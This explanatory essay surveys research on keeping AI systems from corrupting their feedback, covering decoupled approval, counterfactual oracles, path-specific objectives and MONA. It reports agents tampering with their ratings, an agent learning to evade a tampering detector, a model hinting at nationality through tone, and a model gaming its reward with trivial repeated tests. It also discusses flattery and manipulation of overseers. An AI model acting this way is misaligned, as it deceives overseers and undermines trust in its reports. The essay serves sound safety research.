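| Rating before execution | The action the agent is about to take | No | Yes |
| Decoupled approval | An action drawn independently | Only when the two draws happen to match | No |

The two draws sometimes match, and the agent may then tamper with the rating of tampering itself. But it is just as likely to tamper when the query is about another action, so on average tampering gains no advantage over other actions.

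The word "decoupled" comes from Everitt and colleagues' 2017 work. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence against a falsely high reward. If the agent can also learn about that reward from other states, it can compare reports. When at most q states give false reports, a majority vote among more than 2q states is always right. Decoupled approval needs no vote, and its queries concern the agent's current state, so the approver rates options that matter there. Counterfactual oracles, which never learn from an answer that a supervisor has read, rely on a similar separation.

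### Why the corruption cancels

Uesato and colleagues first apply the idea to policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust the policy's parameters θ slightly after each step. Write π(k | s) for the probability that the policy chooses k in state s. The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. Each step of training then goes as follows:

1. Observe the state s.
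2. Draw an action a and a query k independently from the policy.
3. Carry out a, and receive the observed rating d̃ of k.
4. Change θ by α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s), where α is a small positive number.

Setting k = a in the second line would turn this back into ordinary approval training.

The proof that additive corruption cancels takes only a few lines. The observed rating is the true approval plus the corruption, so the expected update, leaving out α, has two parts:

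```
E[d̃ ∇ log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k) ∇ log π(k|s)] + E[c_s′ ∇ log π(k|s)]
```

The corruption c_s′ depends on the action, while the gradient depends on the query. Since the agent draws the two independently, the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations:

```
E[c_s′ ∇ log π(k|s)] = E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k|s)]
```

The last factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1 however θ changes:

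```
E[∇ log π(k|s)] = Σ π(k|s) × ∇π(k|s) / π(k|s) = ∇ Σ π(k|s) = ∇1 = 0
```

Only the update from the true approval is left. The argument fails for ordinary approval training because the corruption and the gradient depend on the same sampled action, so the expectation of their product doesn't factor.

This result is about the average direction of each update. For a policy that mixes two fixed strategies, Uesato and colleagues also prove that the average update never lowers the expected true approval. They do not prove that a neural network will reach the best policy, since training can get stuck even when the feedback is perfect.

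### Work or tamper

Consider an agent with two actions. Working earns a true approval of 1. Tampering earns 0, but adds 5 to whatever rating the agent receives on that step. The observed ratings are:

| Action taken | Rating if the query is "work" | Rating if the query is "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 6 | 5 |

Under ordinary training, the query always matches the action, so working is rated 1 and tampering 5, which favours tampering. Under decoupled training, if the agent is equally likely to work or tamper, "work" gets an average rating of (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 and "tamper" gets (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5. More generally, if the agent tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 5p and 5p, so working scores 1 higher for every p.

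The individual updates show how the cancellation works. Let one parameter z control the odds, so that the probability of working is 1 / (1 + e^−z). At even odds, the gradient is 0.5 for "work" and −0.5 for "tamper":

| Action taken | Query | Observed rating | Change in z, before multiplying by α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 6 | 3 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 5 | −2.5 |

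The four cases are equally likely, and their average is 0.25, the same as without corruption. Ordinary training would include only the cases where action and query match, which average −1. But a single decoupled update can still be badly wrong. The −2.5 in the last row makes tampering more likely and is ten times the size of the average update. Larger corruptions add more noise, so training needs more steps to average it out.

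The approver in this example doesn't have to recognise tampering to rate it 0, because it gets no work done. But an action that does the work and also tampers would get the same approval as one that only does the work. Decoupled training would then neither encourage nor discourage the tampering.

### When tampering favours itself

The method becomes less reliable if tampering raises some ratings more than others. Suppose the bonus of 5 applies only to queries about tampering. "Work" then gets 1 and "tamper" gets 5p on average, where p is the probability that the agent tampers, so training favours tampering once p exceeds 20%. If the agent starts out tampering half the time, "tamper" averages 2.5 and the agent learns to tamper. If it starts out tampering 10% of the time, "tamper" averages 0.5 and training makes tampering rarer still. With a bonus of 50, the threshold falls to 2%.

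Other kinds of corruption do less damage:

| Effect of tampering on the rating | Average for "work" | Average for "tamper" | Decoupled training favours work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to any rating | 1 + 5p | 5p | Always |
| Replaces any rating with 5 | 1 + 4p | 5p | Whenever p is below 1 |
| Swaps the ratings of the two actions | 1 − p | p | When p is below 0.5 |
| Adds 5 only to ratings of tampering | 1 | 5p | When p is below 0.2 |

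The method therefore works if corruption is additive and doesn't depend on the query, but it doesn't require these conditions. For example, replacing every rating with 5 destroys information but doesn't reverse the preference, as long as the agent sometimes works.

Uesato and colleagues call actions that specifically improve their own ratings *self-aggrandizing*, and they think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. For example, an assistant that disables a failing test might leave a comment arguing that such tests waste time. If the comment persuades the programmer, they will rate disabling tests more highly, but not other plans. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the guarantee might still hold if the agent is unlikely enough to choose self-aggrandizing actions at each step. This is true in the example, but the probability must be lower when the corruption is larger, and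 a designer may not know how large it will be.

Decoupling protects the rating from the influence of the action taken, but the query can also influence the approver directly. If the assistant from the flattery example words its own queries, it still gains by praising the programmer's code in them, whatever action it takes.

### Q-learning and a hidden common cause

Uesato and colleagues also adapt Q-learning, where the agent acts on an estimate Q(s, k) of each action's value. After each rating, it moves the estimate for the queried action towards what it observed:

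```
Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d̃
```

Independent draws are not enough to make this work. Imagine that the agent tampers 90% of the time during one half of training and 10% during the other, with tampering again adding 5 to any rating:

| Query | Average rating in the 90% half | Average rating in the 10% half | Average of all ratings received | Average with each half counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
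| Work | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Tamper | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

In both halves, "work" is rated 1 higher than "tamper". But nine tenths of the queries about tampering come in the half when the agent is mostly tampering, so over all of training "tamper" has the higher average rating, 4.1 to 1.9. This is confounding, because the policy is a common cause of the action and the query, and the two become correlated when the policy changes over time.

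An importance-sampling correction fixes this by giving more weight to queries the policy was unlikely to make. The learning rate α becomes a constant divided by the product of the number of visits to the state and π(k | s), the probability of the query. In the example, both halves then count equally and "work" again has the higher estimate. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference between the true approvals. Policy gradients don't need this correction because ∇ log π = ∇π / π, which already divides by the probability of the query.

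They tested this in a tiny environment with two actions. The desired action had a true approval of 1, and the other had a true approval of 0 but led to a corruption of 10. They trained each version 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the estimates favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps. Decoupled Q-learning achieved this in 98% of runs with the correction but only 15% without it, and ordinary approval Q-learning achieved it in none.

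The two decoupled versions used the same feedback function, yet they usually learned opposite behaviour. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the feedback alone doesn't reveal what a system is optimising. One has to derive the objective from the algorithm by treating training as a random process and working out where it leads. They note that this is harder for the many systems that combine several losses or run optimisers inside other optimisers. This also limits incentive analysis with causal influence diagrams, since anyone who draws a utility node assumes they already know the objective.

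### The Unlock Door experiment

The main experiment, from 2020, takes place in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stores each rating the agent receives as feedback. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next rating, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first.

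No human took part. The approver was a neural network that the experimenters had already trained on the true rewards, using feedback the agent could not alter. It rated each action by how much better it expected the action to be than the average action, and it gave no penalty for tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the observed rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The results are averages over two training runs with different random seeds:

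| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

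Most of the drop in tampering came before any decoupling. Tampering fell from 78% to 18% when Uesato and colleagues replaced standard training with myopic training on approval. They explain that a myopic agent doesn't take extra steps to create chances to tamper. The approval-trained agents collected apples as intended until they came across a block, then threw it or carried it around before going back to the apples.

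Decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so the remaining cases are probably mostly accidents. Each method was run only twice, but the two runs differed by less than 3 percentage points for every method except standard reinforcement learning, so the 12-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in reward from 13.4 to 13.7 is too small to mean much.

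Two other sets of tests help show when decoupling matters. In a simpler task where Uesato and colleagues used an approver trained to avoid tampering, all the approval-trained agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. But in 1,000 small random environments with large corruptions, the decoupled policy gradient always reached at least 80% of the approver's own true reward, while the ordinary approval version did so in only 35% of them.

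They also tried detecting tampering and punishing it. Their detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, often undetected. A detector may still be useful alongside decoupling, which removes the reward for evading the detector.

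It is unclear how well this would work with a human approver. The simulated approver answered instantly through roughly 100 million steps and had learned from the true rewards. A person would have to judge actions without seeing their results, because nobody carries those actions out. Accuracy may be the harder requirement. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced a perfect approver with a learned one in a small grid world. The best agent trained with the learned approver never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect approver, though it also had far less training.

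### Related tests on language models

The closest experiments with language models test related ideas but do not draw actions and queries independently. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition the model's grade was its reward, while in another the model still graded itself but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

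On a summarising task, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it was not. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where right answers are clear, the gap was close to zero or negative when the grade was not the reward. So rewarding the grade made the models inflate it, but on summaries much of the inflation remained without that reward, which Africa and Ting attribute to overconfidence. Their remedy also needs an external measure of accuracy, whereas decoupled approval has to work with feedback the agent can still corrupt.

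Farquhar and colleagues report that a scheme they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval failed. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and a frozen model then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The training data were biased so that nationality predicted the correct decision. The experimenters rated each rewrite by how well the frozen model's decision turned out. The first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the frozen model responded to the hints.

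This shows that separating an agent from its own later decisions is not enough if its rating still depends on what its action leads to. It doesn't refute decoupled approval, because the ratings came from the consequences of the same rewrite being judged.

### The link that decoupling cuts

In causal terms, ordinary approval training has two paths from an action to its rating:

```
Action → True approval → Observed rating
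Action → Corruption → Observed rating
```

Decoupled approval gives each path its own starting point:

```
Query → True approval → Observed rating
Action taken → Corruption → Observed rating
```

Training credits the rating to the query, which is the action submitted for rating, so the query is the decision to analyse. No directed path runs from the query through the corruption to the rating, so by the graphical criterion there is no instrumental control incentive on the corruption. A diagram that treats the action taken as the decision would still contain such a path. The choice of diagram therefore depends on the update rule. Uncorrected Q-learning shows that even a diagram with the right arrows can be misleading if it omits the policy as a common cause.

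*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two general ways to remove tampering incentives. One is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function. The other is to base its reward on something it cannot influence, such as the user's true preferences. Decoupled approval instead leaves the agent able to change the ratings, but training gives it no credit for doing so.

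The causal test for agents reveals the same cut. Suppose the experimenter changes the bonus for tampering from 5 to 0 and trains the work-or-tamper agent again. Under ordinary training, it switches from tampering to working. Under decoupled training, it learns to work in both cases. If the approver instead begins to prefer tampering, the decoupled agent follows. Its decision rule therefore responds to the approver's rule but no longer to the mechanism of the corruption:

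```
Ordinary training:   Approver's rule → Agent's rule ← Mechanism of Corruption
Decoupled training:  Approver's rule → Agent's rule
```

This doesn't make the approver the source of agency, because the approver's own rule for rating actions would also have to respond to their consequences. The approver in Unlock Door was a fixed network. If the apples had become worthless, it would have kept approving of collecting them, and the agent would have kept collecting them. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from an approver without learning to corrupt the ratings, but it doesn't test whether a human approver would guide the agent well.

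A trained model may also have a reason to tamper even if training never rewarded it for tampering. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on what it believes its grader rewards, either as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Such a model might tamper with its approver's judgment to serve that goal.

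## Approval from a human the action has not influenced

Decoupled approval removes the credit an AI would get for corrupting a rating, but the rating may still come from a person the AI has influenced. Under counterfactual approval, the AI instead chooses the action that a human would approve of if the action had not influenced them. Once the AI has acted, the action may have influenced the human, so a designer needs some other way to find out what they would have said without that influence.

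### Answers that nobody reads

One way is to hide the AI's output now and then. An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that does nothing except answer questions. It can still affect the world through its answers. If it predicts that a company will do badly and investors believe it, they sell their shares and the prediction comes true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer:

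1. A person asks about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits to see how F turns out and scores the answer.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

```
reward = I × S(F, o)
```

Here I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², so the best answer is the expected value of F. Since the oracle is rewarded only for erased answers, it does best by giving the expected value F would have if nobody read its answer. This is true however rare erasures are. If they happen 1% of the time, every answer's expected reward is a hundredth of what it would be under constant erasure, so the ranking of answers stays the same.

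Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a fixed profit if the prediction stayed hidden. If the prediction became public, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would earn 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, and publishing this answer raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers would do best by answering 10.5, because the profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That answer would be exactly right, but only because publishing it raised the profit to that figure. In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. Its published forecasts are therefore less accurate, but it has no incentive to use them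 to influence profits.

Everitt and colleagues draw this design with two copies of the world:

```
Answer → World where people read the answer
Answer → Reward ← World where nobody reads the answer
```

No path leads from the answer through either world to the reward, so the AI has no instrumental control incentive on what people do after reading the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning.

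One could use such an oracle for approval by asking it how the programmer will rate a plan. During an erasure, the programmer rates the plan without seeing the prediction, so the prediction cannot influence them, although the plan still can because they have to read it.

The design also requires questions whose answers the automated system can check during an erasure. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. People must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then take into account the second's influence.

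A commenter on the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that this could happen without anyone intending it. If several firms each run their own oracle on the stock market and hide answers at different times, each oracle learns from days on which the others' predictions moved prices. Another commenter, Alex Turner, objects that the score comes from a physical device, which a capable enough system might attack. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the device is safe from manipulation.

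### Reviewing one action in a hundred

Christiano applies a similar idea to actions in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a heavily biased coin. If the coin comes up heads, which in his example happens 0.001% of the time, the system consults a human. Either way, it predicts what the human would say if consulted, and acts on the prediction.

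Suppose a coding assistant takes 10,000 actions a month and the programmer reviews a random 1% of them. Each action is either a quick edit or a slower edit that makes a backup first. The programmer likes quick edits, so the assistant predicts that the programmer would approve of them and makes 10,000 quick edits. Then the programmer loses some work and starts to rate backups higher. Once the assistant learns this from the reviews, it makes a backup in all 10,000 of the next month's actions, although the programmer still judges only 100 of them.

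Other arrangements would give different results:

| Arrangement | Actions the programmer judges | Actions that change once the programmer prefers backups |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer considers every action carefully | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Programmer approves every action without reading it | 10,000 | 0 |
| Programmer reviews 1%, and the assistant learns from the reviews | 100 | 10,000 |
| Programmer reviews 1%, and nobody uses the reviews | 100 | 0 |

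Whether a person is present in an episode is therefore separate from whether they influence the decision rule. Presence is an ordinary variable, whether the human gives a judgment in this particular run. Influence is a link between mechanisms, from the human's rule to the AI's. By Baum and Laux's definition, the programmer who reviews 1% of actions is not in the loop, since every action can go ahead without them. If an experimenter forced a single review to be a "no", that action would still happen, because the assistant acts on its prediction. But if the experimenter changed the programmer's rule for judging actions, the whole month's work would change.

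This works only if the assistant cannot tell which actions the programmer will review. Otherwise it could behave well in those 100 cases and differently in the other 9,900. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, Christiano therefore has the random choice happen after the system has decided what to do. The reviewed actions are then a fair sample of all its actions, so a system that behaves well on them should behave well on the rest.

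A fair sample can still miss rare mistakes. If the programmer would object to 200 of the 10,000 actions and each has a 1% chance of review, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. If they would object to only 10, the chance is about 10%. When the sample misses a mistake, the assistant has to predict the objection from other things it knows about the programmer. Christiano thinks a strong predictor could do this, just as someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker does not want them dropped. A weak predictor would make some mistakes that a live reviewer would have caught.

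Random selection doesn't by itself keep the reviewer free of influence, because an action taken before the review may already have changed the reviewer's mind. The post on counterfactual oracles, which treats Christiano's scheme and the oracle as the same idea, separately requires that the system's output have no effect on how people produce the training labels. For an approval loop, this could mean holding back the selected actions until the review is over. This is a small burden when only 1% of actions have to wait, but it doesn't undo the effect of the other 9,900 actions on the programmer working alongside the system.

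### Judging plans by today's opinions

Another option is to have the human judge a plan before it can influence them. Demski (2018) arrives at this idea in *Stable Pointers to Value II* by considering wireheading, which means getting reward by taking control of its source. An AI that evaluates plans with its current utility function has no reason to rewrite that function.

However, if the utility function measures how much a human likes the plan, the AI may still gain by manipulating the human. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. Christiano's approval-directed agents avoid it, in Demski's account, by moving the human into the loop that evaluates plans. Suppose a programmer would rate two plans as follows:

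| Plan | Rating today | Rating after the plan has run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the slow tests | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Persuade the programmer that tests waste time, then delete them | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An assistant that maximises the later rating chooses persuasion, while one that goes by today's rating rewrites the tests.

Today's opinions can then become something for the AI to protect. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows this in a small grid world. The agent's task is to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent walks past the user, who corrects it. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain squares. The paper compares three kinds of agent:

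| How the agent evaluates plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its current function, taking into account that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current function, as if it would go on following that function | Neither avoids the user nor tampers, and collects diamonds |

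An assistant of the second kind would have a reason to keep the programmer from hearing good arguments for a different approach, because the programmer's new opinions would redirect its later work. The third kind provably has no such reason if the reward function is "private", meaning that it has no direct effect on the world outside the agent. This assumption is plausible for a program on a computer but not for a person, because people act on their opinions. Suppose today's programmer gives high marks to any outcome in which the project ships early. If they came to trust the assistant blindly, they would stop holding up releases and the project would ship sooner. The assistant could gain by winning that trust, even though only today's opinions count. Asking today's programmer to rate the plan as well as its outcome gives them a chance to object, provided they notice what the plan would do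 to them.

The paper's other proposal is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid world, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the function, so it collects diamonds. This version allows for changes of mind, but it can ignore legitimate ones. Suppose the assistant's work exposes a bug, and the programmer learns that deleting tests is dangerous. Under the safe policy, the programmer would never have seen the bug, so the assistant disregards what they learned. The assistant may still have a reason to find out more about what the programmer would have wanted, which the paper mentions could lead to forceful interrogation.

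### Ignoring effects that run through the approver

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give these ideas a general form. They separate out the *delicate* part of the world's state, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are their example, and an approver's state of mind is another. The AI's objective then counts every effect of an action except those that run through the delicate part. Write Z for the delicate state:

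```
score of action a = utility if the AI does a,
                    with Z as it would have been under a default action
```

In the earlier flattery example, Z is the programmer's state of mind, and the default is a candid presentation. The score is based on the state of mind that a candid presentation would have produced, so the right plan scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, whether or not the assistant flatters the programmer. The assistant still has a reason to propose the right plan, but no reason to flatter.

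The assistant has no reason to avoid flattery either, so it might flatter everyone if flattering text were slightly easier to produce. Carey and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise an AI for changing things and so make it try to avoid change. An AI with a path-specific objective merely doesn't try to cause change.

A toy experiment shows the difference. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues made the person's position the delicate state and scored every action as if the person were still on the path, so the agent took the long route. When they made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed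 the person in by accident and then took the short path. The agent responds to changes in the delicate state but doesn't try to cause them.

Several of the schemes described so far are versions of this objective, with different assumptions about the delicate state:

| Scheme | Delicate state used in the score |
|---|---|
| Current reward function, or a frozen model of someone's preferences | As it is now |
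| Counterfactual reward function | As it would be under a safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | As it would be after a separate draw from the AI's own policy |

All of them need the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. In their second experiment, a simulated recommendation system, users' preferences were unstable because users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An approver's attention would be unstable in the same way if the approver gradually stopped reading closely because the assistant was usually right.

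When an action's effects unfold over several steps, designers also can't measure from experiments alone how much of the effect ran through the delicate state. They need a simulation or further assumptions. In the case of the programmer who approves the assistant's actions, somebody would have to estimate what state of mind the programmer would be in now if the assistant had been candid for the past six months. Somebody also has to decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

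### When the model learns from people's reactions

Most of these designs use a model of the human in place of the human. In the recommender example from *Agent Incentives*, the system tries to maximise the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts:

```
Original opinion → Model of the user → Predicted clicks ← Recommendation
Original opinion → Influenced opinion ← Recommendation
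```

Nothing leads from the influenced opinion to the predicted clicks, so the graphical criterion finds no control incentive on it. Kenton and colleagues object that this conclusion depends on where the predictions came from. Companies usually train such a model on records of what people clicked after seeing recommendations. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would be different, the model would make different predictions, and the recommender would learn a different rule:

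```
How recommendations change opinions → How the model predicts clicks → Recommender's rule
```

This path runs between mechanisms, so the influence diagram doesn't show it. Kenton and colleagues interpret it as goal-directed influence because the system adapts to how its recommendations change people.

The same thing can happen with approval. Suppose a company trains a model on records of how programmers rated candid and flattering presentations of the right plan, freezes the model, and trains an assistant to maximise the approval it predicts. What the assistant learns depends on how the programmers in the records reacted to praise:

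| Effect of praise on the programmers | Approval after candour | Approval after flattery | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxes them | 0.6 | 0.8 | To flatter |
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | No preference |
| Makes them all attentive | 0.6 | 0.5 | To be candid |

The current programmer's mood can't affect the assistant's score, since the model is frozen. In the first case, the assistant still flatters them because flattery worked on earlier programmers.

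Kenton and colleagues think the recommender's designers probably had a different procedure in mind, similar to a path-specific objective. If the company's model predicted how programmers would rate each plan after a candid presentation, the assistant would have no reason to flatter them. But the influence diagram is the same whichever way the company builds the model. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only if no mechanism other than the decision rules responds to another mechanism. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases.

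The condition is much less reasonable for counterfactual approval, because a learned approver is meant to change when the human's rule changes, and the condition forbids that kind of link. If the learned approver were treated as a decision-maker, like the critic that advises an actor, its rule could respond to other mechanisms. But the system would then have two decision-makers, so the single-agent criterion would no longer apply. In either case, a safety argument has to include which human reactions the model learned from, because a model that learns from reactions to persuasion passes on the human's weaknesses as well as the standards it would learn from considered judgments about plans.

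### The imagined approver

A model can also be wrong about the person. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, discusses two problems that Demski raised. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is the training method Christiano proposed for such agents. Byrnes doubts it would work but thinks approval-direction may be worth saving.) The first problem is that a real human can't evaluate all the plans an advanced AI considers. Byrnes estimates that even one person considers millions of plans a year in daily life, and useful AI work might require billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned model therefore has to evaluate plans in the person's place, and its judgments may differ from the person's.

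The second problem is that the person's knowledge limits the AI's performance. If an AI is inventing new technology and comes across an idea its supervisor has never heard of, an accurate imitation of the supervisor can't usefully evaluate it. Christiano answers that the imagined overseer can have days to think and a staff of assistants, but this helps only if the model can predict what the overseer would conclude after all that thinking.

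Byrnes finds an everyday version of the design in human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, so Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan seems bad to him and he usually drops it. The imagined Hugh judges the plan before it can fool the real Hugh. Byrnes takes this as evidence that such a design is compatible with powerful general intelligence, but doesn't know whether it leads to a safe AI.

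One commenter doubted that people are good evidence here, suggesting that the most brilliant people may go into mathematics rather than philosophy because others can check their results there. If so, people also do worse when their approvers can't follow them. Byrnes replied that the analogy was narrower. A physicist may try to live up to a religious figure or a cartoon character who could never have judged string theory, which affects the physicist's conduct without limiting the physics. This seems right about honesty, but it doesn't solve the second problem for an AI whose technical plans also need approval. Another commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explaining its ideas until the simulated human understands them. That could raise the limit, though it would also give the AI practice at being convincing.

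The first commenter also asked what would correct an imagined approver who drifts away from what is good. Byrnes had no answer and said that the post offered no plan for alignment. Christiano's random reviews do provide a correction, because they repeatedly check the model against the real person. That check isn't possible when the approver is fictional, such as a cartoon character. The reviews also can't correct mistakes that the real person shares.

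Another comment suggested that an AI might come to care about the approval of other AIs like itself. If many copies took their standards from one another, each would still act on imagined approval, but changes in what humans approve of might no longer affect any of them.

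## Training process or trained model: where the adaptation happens

A model that imitates an approver and an assistant that learned from the approver's ratings both keep the same standards until someone trains them again. To pass the causal test, a system must change its decision rule when the rule's effects change, so it isn't clear that a model can pass once its training has ended.

Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat as an example. Suppose someone replaces the heater it controls with a unit that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the unit on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the cooling unit would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

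Kenton and colleagues reason the same way about reinforcement learning. A frozen policy has stopped learning, so it behaves as before if its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent, while the frozen policy usually isn't. They consider this an insight and not just an inconvenience, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

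A frozen policy can still do harm. The thermostat with the wrong unit, for example, cools a cold room every time, and a policy can keep following a plan long after the reasons for choosing it have stopped applying.

### When approval is the training signal

In the earlier loop with two plans, the chances of success change from 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.4. The programmer reviews every proposal and at first approves only plan 2. This table gives the programmer's average benefit after the change:

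| Assistant | Programmer knows of the change | Programmer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen before the change | 0 (rejects plan 2) | −0.2 (approves plan 2) |
| Retrained on approval | 0.8 (approves plan 1) | −0.2 (approves plan 2) |
| Retrained on outcomes | 0.8 (approves plan 1) | 0 (rejects plan 1) |

If the assistant is frozen, only the programmer can adapt. They can stop a bad plan, but they can't get the assistant to offer the good one. Retraining the assistant brings back the two patterns from the earlier loop. An assistant trained on approval responds to results through the programmer, while one trained on outcomes responds to them directly.

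Before the change, all three assistants propose plan 2, so watching a deployed model in familiar conditions can't show whether its training followed a person's judgment or the results themselves. Finding out requires changing the results while the person's judgment stays the same, retraining the model, and seeing whether the model changes.

Outcome training looks better in the last column because the example assumes that the assistant's score correctly measures the programmer's benefit. In practice the measure is often flawed, and training then leads to actions that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Approval training relies on a person to judge what actions will lead to, which protects against some hacks but limits the AI to what that person can recognise as useful.

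### MONA: credit for one step at a time

MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, combines the two kinds of training. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It targets hacks that take several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not sufficient for the high reward. Write s for the current situation and a for the action:

```
Ordinary training maximises:  r(s, a) + expected sum of later rewards
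MONA maximises:               r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)
```

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training doesn't use later rewards to reinforce earlier actions. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only because the overseer considers each step useful at the time.

For example, suppose a coding assistant writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. An overseer rates the tests, and the code earns the share of the tests it passes. With invented numbers:

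| Tests | Rating of the tests | Reward for the code | Total that ordinary training maximises | What MONA maximises when the AI writes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy. MONA favours thorough tests as long as the overseer likes them slightly more than trivial ones, even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick.

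Much ordinary chatbot training already resembles this. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, pointed out in an interview with Daniel Filan that training on human ratings typically optimises a single response at a time. The difference matters more for agents that work for hours before anyone judges the result.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used a task like this one. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote the code. A second copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention coverage. The code's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the experimenters told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran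 each method ten times.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was hacking its reward. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. The ordinary model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on thorough tests it hadn't written. Both methods used the same ratings, so the difference came from whether training credited the tests with the code's later reward.

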